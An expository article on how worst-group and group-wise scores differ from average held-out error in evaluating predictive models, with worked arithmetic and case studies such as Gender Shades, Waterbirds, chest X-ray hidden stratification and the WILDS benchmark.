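# Worst-case and group-wise evaluation of predictive models compared with average held-out performance

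## What average and worst-case scores measure

A predictive model takes a description of a case, such as a chest X-ray or a loan application, and predicts something its user does not yet know. The usual score is its average error on cases that were not in its training data. Worst-case and group-wise evaluation instead measure its performance on the part of the data where it does worst, or under the least favourable mix of cases it might face. The two kinds of score can differ widely for the same model, mostly because errors on a small group have little effect on the average.

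### Loss, risk and held-out data

A loss is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the two standard examples. The 0-1 loss, for classification, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The squared loss, for quantities, is the square of the difference between the predicted and true values, so a forecast of 12 when the truth is 10 has a loss of 4. The risk of a model is its expected loss under a stated distribution, which specifies which cases occur and how often. Under the 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability that the model gets the next case wrong.

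An analyst cannot compute a model's average loss on future cases exactly, because those cases have not arrived, but can estimate it by setting some data aside, training the model on the rest, and taking the mean loss on the data set aside. This estimate is the average held-out error. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, an online text from a French computing laboratory, states that the held-out data must play no part in training, including tuning the model's settings. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split into training and test data as the one simple trick on which the whole field depends.

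Held-out error estimates a model's risk only under the distribution that produced the held-out data. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, recount a 2001 exchange on this point. The statistician Leo Breiman had written that "predictive accuracy on test sets is the criterion for how good the model is". David Cox answered that a black-box approach might be preferable where the model is applied to situations like those in its data, but that prediction under quite different conditions was more hazardous. Breiman agreed with the second point.

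Cox's "quite different conditions" are now called distribution shift, which means that the cases a model is used on come from a different distribution than its training and test cases. Subpopulation shift is much easier to reason about than the other forms. It concerns data divided into groups that someone has defined in advance by an attribute (such as hospital, dialect or age band), by the label, or by a combination of the two. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formalises it as a change in the groups' shares between training and use, while the distribution within each group stays the same. For example, a hospital that opens a geriatric ward sees more old patients, but they are much like the old patients it saw before.

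### The average as a weighted sum of group risks

Suppose the groups do not overlap and together cover all the data. Write p_g for the share of group g and R_g for the model's risk on that group alone. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a population of users in this way, as a mixture of groups in fixed proportions. The overall risk R is then the sum of the group risks, each weighted by its share:

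R = p_1 R_1 + p_2 R_2 + … + p_m R_m

Average error weights each group by its share of the test cases, so a high error rate in a small group may barely change it. For example, a test set might have 10,000 cases, with 9,500 in a large group and 500 in a small one. Model A errs on 5% of each group, which makes 475 mistakes plus 25. Model B errs on 3% of the large group and 43% of the small one, which makes 285 plus 215. Both models make 500 mistakes, an average error of 5%. Collecting more test data with the same mix of groups would not separate them on average error, because their underlying average risks are equal.

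The same formula gives a limit on how bad things can be in any one group. Assume the loss is never negative. Then every term in the sum is at least zero, so the single term p_g R_g cannot exceed the total R. Dividing by the share gives

R_g ≤ R / p_g

For the large group in the example, the limit is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. For the small group it is 0.05 / 0.05, which is 100%. A model with an average error of 5% could therefore be wrong on every single case in the small group, provided it made no mistakes elsewhere. An average is thus a good guarantee for a majority and close to no guarantee for a small minority. (The assumption about the sign matters. If a trading model's profits count as negative losses, large gains in one group can cancel ruin in another, and the bound fails.)

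Small groups are common in practice. One of the twelve datasets that Yang and colleagues assembled has 338,134 chest X-rays for training, and its smallest group has 574 of them, about 0.17%. If the test data had the same shares, a model that misclassified every image in that group and no others would have an accuracy above 99.8%. Hashimoto and colleagues use the term "representation disparity" when a model has low average risk but high worst-group risk because a group makes up a small share of the data.

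The bound also gives a maximum size for the worst subgroup when both error rates are known. In the face-analysis audit *CIFA* (2026), an image classifier was right on 92.34% of cases overall in one dataset and on 65.91% in its worst subgroup. The error rates are therefore 7.66% and 34.09%, and dividing the first by the second shows that the subgroup can make up at most about 22% of the test images. A larger subgroup with that error rate would have pushed the overall error rate above 7.66%.

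Division by the group's share also appears in current theory. *ReCIRC* (2026) concerns conformal risk control, a family of methods that adjust a model to keep its expected loss under a chosen target. In its simplest group result, the risk in any group exceeds the target by at most the average size of an error term divided by the group's probability. For a group of 1%, this multiplies the error term by 100. A variant that uses the error term's root mean square, a stricter measure, multiplies it by only 10.

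### The worst case over a family of distributions

An average score measures a model's performance under one distribution. A worst-case score covers a set of test distributions that the evaluator wants to allow for, which the optimisation literature calls an uncertainty set or ambiguity set. The worst-case risk is the model's highest risk under any distribution in that set.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, take as their family every possible mixture of a fixed list of groups. For the two models above, that means letting the small group's share run from nothing to everything:

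| Share of the small group in use | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% (as in the test data) | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 23% |
| 100% | 5% | 43% |

Model B is the better choice if the small group becomes rarer than in the test data, and the worse choice if it becomes more common. Its error is highest in the last row, where every case belongs to the small group.

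The maximum risk over the infinitely many mixtures in the family equals the largest of the m group risks. Let q_g be the share of group g in a new mixture. The shares are non-negative and add up to one, so the risk under the new mixture, the sum of q_g R_g, is a weighted average of the group risks. It cannot exceed the largest group risk, and it equals that risk when all the weight is on the worst group, a mixture that belongs to the family. Sagawa and colleagues explain this in terms of linear programming, where a linear function on a set with flat sides and corners attains its optimum at a corner, and here each corner is a single group.

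The calculation no longer uses the test-set shares p_g, so a group that makes up 0.17% of the test set counts as much as one that makes up 88%. The result also depends on the family containing every mixture. If the analyst is confident that the small group will never exceed 20% of cases, the worst mixture has that group at 20%, and model B's worst-case error is 11% instead of 43%. Tail averages, which take the mean of the worst fraction of losses, similarly limit how small a part of the data can be.

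Optimising for the worst case usually lowers average performance. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from principal component analysis, a technique that compresses data onto a few directions and scores them by how much of the data's variation they retain. The data come equally from two domains. The best single direction for the pooled data retains 45% of the variation overall, with 90% in one domain and 0% in the other. The direction with the best worst case retains 36% in each domain, nine points below the pooled average. Fries and colleagues also prove that the worst-case choice stays optimal over new domains, as long as their covariance matrices (the tables of how the variables vary together) are mixtures of the ones already seen.

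### What each score supports

An average held-out error estimates how often the model will err on future cases that resemble the test data, so someone planning staff or costs can use it directly. A worst-case risk is an upper bound on the model's error across all mixtures of the groups. Model A's error will not exceed 5% under any mixture of the two groups, while model B's overall error may never reach its bound of 43%.

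The worst-group score is a ceiling on error only while the makeup of each group stays the same. Suppose that model A errs half the time on an unidentified tenth of the small group and never on the rest. Its error in the group is still 5%. If use of the model shifts towards that tenth, the error rises towards 50%, an increase that the worst-group score does not reveal.

Choosing by the worst case goes back to 1939, when the statistician Abraham Wald introduced the principle of minimising the maximum risk (Freeman, 2008, *Abraham Wald*). In Wald's theory, a decision maker lists the states of the world that seem possible, works out the risk of each procedure in every state, and, under the minimax rule, picks the procedure whose highest risk is lowest. Wald considered this rule reasonable when a prior probability distribution over the states does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter (quoted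 in Manski and Tetenov, 2023, *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*).

Wald's risk also averaged over all the training samples one might have drawn, whereas machine learning researchers normally compute a worst-case score for one trained model. Dominitz and Manski regard omitting this average as a serious loss, since the model's training sample may happen to be a favorable one.

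Minimax has long been criticized as too pessimistic. Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and proposed judging a choice by its regret, the gap between its loss and the lowest loss attainable in the same state. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) likens the rule to a game against a malevolent Nature that sees your move and then picks the worst outcome, regardless of the evidence about which outcomes are plausible. The criticism seems right when the worst case is taken over far-fetched distributions, but it has less force for named groups. Even if nobody ever deploys model B on the small group alone, the people in that group already face a 43% error rate without any distribution shift.

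### Three choices behind every worst-case score

A worst-case score depends on the choice of loss, family and method of combining the results. Changing any of these can change which model looks better.

The choice of loss can change which group is worst off. Suppose a screening test misses the condition in 4% of the people in one group and raises false alarms for 10% of the people in another, with no other errors. Under the 0-1 loss the second group is worse off, at 0.10 against 0.04. If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, the first group is worse off, at 0.20 against 0.10. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) treated the 0-1 loss as a simplification of theoretical interest. It is still a simplification, convenient when nobody has worked out how serious each kind of error is. Some familiar scores do not fit the weighted sum above. Precision, the fraction of a model's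 positive calls that are correct, is a ratio in which each group's weight depends on how often the model flags its members.

A narrow family of distributions, such as data from two hospitals, leaves most possible changes uncovered. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad one, such as every distribution within some distance of the training data, can lead to models that handle implausible cases at the expense of likely ones. They define their groups using prior knowledge of spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in most of the training data but fail in some groups. This keeps the family realistic, but it requires knowing beforehand where the model is likely to go wrong.

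A group-wise score combines losses twice, first within each group and then across groups. Within a group, nearly everyone takes the mean loss. Manski and Tetenov see no compelling reason to look only at the mean and suggest also using quantiles of the loss, though they study how loss varies across possible training samples. Across groups, one option is to take the maximum, and another is group-balanced accuracy, which weights every group equally. With equal weights, model A has an error of 5% and model B has an error of 23%, the mean of its group errors of 3% and 43%.

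Some measures combine worst-case and average scores. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports a "worst" accuracy that is an average of minimums. For each attribute, it splits the test set into four groups by attribute value and label and takes the lowest group accuracy. It then averages these minimums over the attributes. With two attributes, a model whose minimums are 50% and 90% scores 70%, the same as a model whose minimums are both 70%.

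## Failures that a good average has hidden

A model can have high average performance and still fail in one group for at least four reasons. The group may be rare in the test data. The model may rely on a spurious correlation that fails in that group. A single label may cover both easy and hard forms of a disease. Or many equally accurate models may fit the training data, only some of which fail in the group. Several of these often occur together, as in the chest X-rays below.

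### Rare groups

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, audited three commercial products that classify a face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The two existing face datasets they examined consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. The authors counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They tested the products in April and May 2017 and found these error rates:

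| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker women made up 21.3% of the people and between 61% and 72% of the errors. (Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which usually means precision. Their figures behave like ordinary error rates, though: for Microsoft and IBM, the four group rates weighted by the groups' shares add up to the overall rate.)

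The new dataset was unusually balanced, and a more typical one would have hidden the problem better. In IJB-A, a face benchmark that the US government released in 2015, darker women were 4.4% of the people and lighter men 59.4%. Applying IJB-A's group shares to the error rates in the table would cut IBM's average error from 12.1% to about 5.1%, and Microsoft's from 6.3% to about 2.2%, without changing either classifier.

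Splitting the data by one attribute at a time also understates the failure. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so an audit by skin type alone would have averaged its best group with its worst, darker-skinned women.

Differences between the parliaments' photographs cannot fully explain the gap. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution and had the widest range of skin types. In this subset, the error rates for darker women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, and Microsoft's product made no errors on anyone else.

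The cause is still unknown, because none of the companies described its training data. The paper suggests that darker skin may be correlated with facial geometry or norms of gender display that were less common in that data. This is plausible, but the audit could not test it.

These products date from 2017, but gaps of this size have not disappeared, as the 26-point gap in the 2026 *CIFA* audit shows.

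### Spurious correlations

To study this cause in isolation, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset in which they controlled the misleading feature. They labelled existing photographs of seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and those of all other species as landbirds. Using outlines that came with the photographs, they then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

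The two kinds of bird and the two kinds of background give four groups. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

A rule based only on the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Standard training minimises the average training loss, so learning the background removes most of the loss and leaves only about 240 images misclassified. A large network can memorise those images individually without learning what a waterbird looks like.

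The measurements fit this account. After one pass through the training data, a standard image network (ResNet50) had a test accuracy of 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group, close to what the background rule would achieve. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy was only 60.0% in the worst group, compared with 97.3% on average. The model had therefore failed to generalise from the rare training images it had fitted.

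To calculate the average of 97.3%, the researchers weighted the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training data. In the test set, they had placed each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to score. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training data, so an error rate of 40% in that group lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

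Sagawa and colleagues found similar gaps in two datasets that, unlike Waterbirds, were not built to contain a correlation as strong as 95%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained a network to recognise blond hair. Blond men appeared in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, and the network's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. On MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in the contradictions because of how crowdworkers wrote the examples. Accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

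More recent results for standard training are similar. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 90.7% average and 64.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The lower average doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse than the one from 2019, because the average on Waterbirds depends heavily on how one weights the groups. When the training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, worst-group accuracy fell to 46.4% and the average to 74.8%.

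Liu and colleagues also checked how much of the gap comes from the background by training and testing a model on images with the backgrounds removed. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, so removing the backgrounds recovered about 21 of the 35 points by which worst-group accuracy had fallen short of 100%. The other 14 or so presumably come from birds that are hard to classify in any setting. Several methods designed to improve worst-group accuracy score above 85.6% with the backgrounds present, which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have overfitted their methods to this benchmark.

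The gap can be much larger on newer datasets. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) introduced SpuCoSun in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. It has four classes and 16 groups, compared with two classes and four groups in Waterbirds. With standard training, average accuracy was 96.0% and worst-group accuracy was 29.3%. Anyone who saw only the averages would probably prefer this model to Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds model, although its worst-group accuracy is less than half as high.

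### Labels that cover easy and hard cases

Unlike the groups in Waterbirds, which are known from the start, the group that matters in medical images often has no label. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, both in the centre of the lung and at its edges. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets that affect a model's training, performance or clinical consequences.

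Their best-known example is pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The researchers took an existing model trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

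The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. A coin flip would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. When the model reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the cases with drains and 60% in those without. (The three AUCs do not fit together exactly. Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so if all three figures used the same healthy X-rays for comparison, the overall value would be about 0.91.)

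The model had apparently learned, in part, to recognise the drain used to treat a pneumothorax. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, and their condition is usually benign, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The overall score came mostly from the patients who least needed the model, so a regulator who relied on it could have approved a tool that was much weaker at detecting untreated cases. The drain's correlation with the diagnosis is spurious, but nobody could have known to check patients with and without drains separately until someone had looked at the errors.

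A model can also fail on a hard subtype when there is no misleading feature. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. It found 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (missing about seven) and 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle (missing about four). These differences are statistically significant but far smaller than those for pneumothorax.

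Poor labels may also partly explain a low score on a subtype. In MURA, a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a model had an AUC of 0.98 on images showing surgical hardware and 0.76 on those showing degenerative joint disease. But the original labels, from which the model learned, marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. The researchers also doubt that the gap matters clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

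*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) says that splitting the test data by recorded attributes is still the standard way to look for systematic failures in medical imaging, but that it misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that clinically important failures do not always match the attributes developers have.

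### Equally accurate models that fail differently

The causes described so far would affect any model trained on the same data in much the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied failures that differ from one training run to the next. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. The choice among these models may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

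One team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between copies. The team then tested the same models on altered images. On heavily pixelated ones, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times the spread on ordinary images. A model's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

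The size of the effect varies a lot with the test. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points for images with altered brightness and 0.2 for ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings. The problem persisted in larger models. Among 30 copies of a bigger network with 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images, the standard deviation was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

The same team found signs of underspecification in two medical models. For diabetic eye disease, they trained ten copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) did not explain this. The evidence for skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of that model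 differed more in their accuracy within some skin types than overall, but the variation looked larger than sampling noise for only one of the four skin types tested, Fitzpatrick type IV (p = 0.03), and the team calls this result exploratory.

Underspecification calls for a different remedy than a spurious correlation. A model that ignores a misleading feature must give up some average accuracy if that feature improves predictions on the training distribution. When the procedure is underspecified, however, a model without the defect may have the same average accuracy, and the developer only needs a further test to pick it out.

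### Where the average predicts performance elsewhere

There is also strong evidence that average accuracy can predict how well a model does on different data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary held-out data against its accuracy on data from a different distribution. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line explained 99.7% of the variance. For satellite images, where the second score was accuracy in the worst region, it explained 98.4%.

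The lines appear after a probit transform, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that fraction of the area to its left. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Changing a model's size, settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

Accuracy can still fall when models lie on the line. Suppose the line has a slope of 0.7 and passes through the origin, as in one of the paper's simulations. A model with 95% accuracy on ordinary data then has about 87.5% on the shifted data, and a model with 90% has about 81.5%. Both lose accuracy but keep their order. The average is therefore much better evidence about which model to choose than about how often it will fail.

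Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Take two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in a space with d dimensions, and a model that separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit transform, the authors prove that, with high probability,

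Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary data)

The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction the model relies on, so the random part of the shift has little effect.

The proof requires the shift to be independent of the model. According to the paper, the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. A worst-case evaluation deliberately does something similar. The theory therefore gives a reason to trust the average under shifts unrelated to the model's weaknesses, but little reason to trust it under shifts that happen to affect them.

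In Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy on the hospitals in the training data did not reliably predict accuracy on a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The variation remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so random seeds alone do not explain it.

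These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues' models cover a wide range of accuracies, so a line fits them well even if each point lies slightly off it. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 all have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so the line would predict nearly the same result for each, and the differences between their actual results are mostly variation around the line. The average helps least when developers choose between models with similar averages, as they often do.

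### Where the relation bends

Across models, the relation between accuracy on a dataset's majority group and accuracy on its minority group is often curved. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets, with the majority group making up about 90% of the training data and the minority group 10%. When they plotted the models' accuracy on one group against their accuracy on the other, the points formed a curve they call a moon shape. The curve was pronounced in the three datasets with a spurious correlation, including Waterbirds, and slight in the three where the minority was merely rare. In controlled experiments, strengthening the spurious correlation in the training data made the curve more pronounced.

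In some parts of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. If the majority makes up 90% of the test set and the minority 10%, average accuracy still rises as long as the minority loses less than nine points for each point the majority gains. For example, if one model scores 90% on the majority and 60% on the minority, and a second scores 94% and 40%, the average is 87% for the first and 88.6% for the second. A developer who chose by the average would pick the second model, although its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from both groups would be 67%, compared with 75% for the first.

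Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data, combined with many irrelevant features, can make accuracy on ordinary data negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. For linear classifiers, they also proved a lower bound on the error under shift and the conditions under which that bound is large.

The average is a good guide to how models rank on shifted data if they differ widely in accuracy and the shift makes the task harder without reversing how any feature they rely on relates to the label, but a poor one if the models are nearly tied or a spurious correlation in the training data fails in use. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data, supports the point about spurious correlations. The methods failed on datasets whose groups were defined by a class and an attribute strongly but spuriously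 correlated with it. When the researchers instead treated each class of the image dataset PACS as its own subpopulation, without such a correlation, the five methods they tested ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

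## Scores computed over named groups

To compute a group-wise score, an evaluator chooses one or more attributes, sorts the test cases into groups by those attributes, computes a base metric such as accuracy in each group, and combines the results into one number. The choice of groups determines which failures the score can detect, and the combining rule determines how much good results in one group can offset bad results in another.

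### Forming the groups

Grouping examples by label as well as by attribute matters most when one label is rare. Suppose that 1,000 online comments mention a religion and 200 of them are toxic. A classifier that labels every comment non-toxic is right on 800 of them, an accuracy of 80%. Splitting the comments by label shows that its accuracy is 100% on the non-toxic comments and 0% on the toxic ones. With two labels, as here, accuracy on the toxic comments is called the true positive rate, and accuracy on the non-toxic comments is called the true negative rate.

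Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give a real case in which the split by label matters. They trained toxicity classifiers with one debiasing method and two lists of suspicious text patterns. Compared with the simpler list, their own list made the classifier wrongly flag fewer non-toxic comments but miss more toxic ones, for comments about each of the eight identities in the data. Accuracy by identity alone would have combined these two changes into one number.

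Using the label to define groups also widens the family of distributions to include changes in how common each label is, including the case where every comment is toxic. That is a sensible precaution for a moderation tool that might face a coordinated attack. Someone who only wants to know how well a model works in each region would probably leave the label out.

Grouping the same test cases by a different attribute can change which method looks better. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, compared methods for recognising animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Their own method, LADDER, had an overall accuracy of 61.7%, against 54.1% for a rival called ARM-CML. With every camera location weighted equally, the two nearly tied, at 50.0% and 49.5%. With every species weighted equally, ARM-CML led by 14.7% to 11.6%. (The species comparison used the F1 score,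 which combines precision with the share of each species' photographs that the model finds, so the grouping may not explain the whole reversal.)

Making a separate group for every combination of attributes quickly produces too many groups. Eight yes-or-no attributes have 256 combinations, or 512 if each is also split by a two-valued label, and many would be almost empty. Evaluators often let the groups overlap instead, so that a comment about Christian women counts once under "Christian" and once under "female".

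### Combining the group scores

Take three models, P, Q and R, and three groups that make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the test cases.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 70% group | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| Accuracy in the 20% group | 90% | 86% | 78% |
| Accuracy in the 10% group | 70% | 76% | 77% |
| Average accuracy | **91.5%** | 86.4% | 79.3% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | **85.0%** | 83.3% | 78.3% |
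| Mean of the worst two groups | 80.0% | **81.0%** | 77.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 70% | 76% | **77%** |
| Best-to-worst gap | 25 points | 12 points | **3 points** |
| Worst accuracy divided by best | 0.74 | 0.86 | **0.96** |

P has the best average and the best group-balanced accuracy. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, call group-balanced accuracy "adjusted accuracy" and note that it equals overall accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from every group. Balancing raises the weight of the smallest group from 10% to a third. P trails Q by six points in that group, but its leads of seven and four points in the other two groups together outweigh that deficit.

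R has the best worst-group accuracy, gap and ratio. But it is only one point more accurate than Q in the weakest group, and eight points less accurate in each of the others. Among 1,000 people with these group shares, R would make one fewer mistake than Q in the smallest group and 72 more in the other groups. Few users would want that trade-off, but an evaluator who looks only at worst-group accuracy would choose R. The mean accuracy of the worst two groups favours Q because it also counts the second-weakest group. The mean over the worst k groups equals worst-group accuracy when k is one, and group-balanced accuracy when k is the number of groups.

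Unlike the minimum, the gap and the ratio can be improved by making the better-off groups worse. If R's accuracy fell to 77% in every group, its gap would shrink to zero without helping anyone. Both scores are useful beside a measure of the level of performance but misleading alone. The ratio also depends on whether it is computed from accuracies or error rates. A model with accuracies of 99% and 98% has a ratio of 0.99, which is more even than the 0.875 of a model with 80% and 70%. Judged by error rates, the first model is less even, because its error rate doubles from 1% to 2% between groups, while the second model's rises by half, from 20% to 30%.

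With hundreds of groups, another option is to report a low percentile of group accuracy, such as the 10th, which about nine in ten groups reach or exceed. This score doesn't reflect how far below that level the remaining groups fall. If accuracy in the worst five of 100 groups fell from 50% to 0%, the 10th percentile would not change, but the mean of the worst ten would drop by 25 points.

Mathematical convenience also affects the choice of score. Pan and colleagues wanted to calculate how changing the mix of training data would change performance, which requires a derivative. Worst-group accuracy has no derivative at points where the worst group changes, so they based their theory on group-balanced accuracy and checked worst-group accuracy by experiment.

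### The WILDS benchmark

*Wilds* (2020) introduced a collection of ten datasets in which the distribution shifts come from real applications. The researchers chose a metric for each dataset together with specialists in its field, so the collection contains most of the rules above. These are five of the ten, with the original results for standard training:

| Task | Rule | Comparison score | Official score |
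|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | Lowest true positive or true negative rate over eight identities | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Predicting star ratings from reviews | 10th percentile of accuracy over reviewers | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Estimating wealth from satellite images | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
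| Finding wheat heads in field photographs | Mean over imaging sessions, equally weighted | 63.3% | 49.6% |

The comparison scores are of two kinds. For comments and reviews, the score is the same model's ordinary average. For the other three, it is the official metric for a model trained partly on cases from the test distribution.

The satellite images fall into 62 categories of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The regions are Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* reports an accuracy of 55.7% in the Americas and 32.3% in Africa. Such models support work like tracking deforestation and mapping populations, so the benchmark's designers wanted uniformly high accuracy, not just good results where data are plentiful.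 The lowest regional accuracy suits that aim, since high accuracy in the Americas does not help an agency working in Africa. When the training data included images from the test period, worst-region accuracy rose by 16 points, so the original low result cannot simply be due to the later images being too hard to classify.

Toxicity classifiers are known to associate toxicity with the mere mention of certain demographic groups. This leads to a low true negative rate on comments that mention those groups, so the designers defined the comment groups by label as well as identity. The eight identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each with the two labels gives 16 overlapping groups. A comment that mentions none of these identities counts toward the average but belongs to no group, so it doesn't affect the worst-group score.

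The review data need a different rule because none of the test reviewers appear in the training set, which has 5,008 other reviewers. The score should therefore show how well the model will do for new reviewers, not guarantee an accuracy for a particular one. A 10th percentile of 53.8% means that about nine in ten new reviewers should get at least that accuracy. The minimum would mostly reflect chance, because there are so many reviewers and each has few reviews.

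The choice of base metric also matters, as the wealth data show. If cities are richer on average, a model could achieve a high correlation over all places merely by distinguishing urban from rural areas. Computing the correlation separately within each type of area removes that shortcut, and taking the lower of the two correlations ensures that a good result in one doesn't hide a poor result in the other.

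Several of the remaining datasets do not use a worst-case score. The metric for the wildlife camera data gives every species equal weight, because rare and endangered animals are the most important to monitor. The metric for tumour detection in a new hospital is average accuracy.

### Results since the benchmark appeared

On satellite images, better average accuracy has brought little improvement in the worst region. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 with standard training reached 46.7% accuracy overall and 30.7% in the worst region. LADDER raised these figures to 50.2% and 31.5%. The overall gain is well outside the variation between training runs, but the worst-region gain is within it. A simpler version of LADDER raised overall accuracy by three points without improving the worst region.

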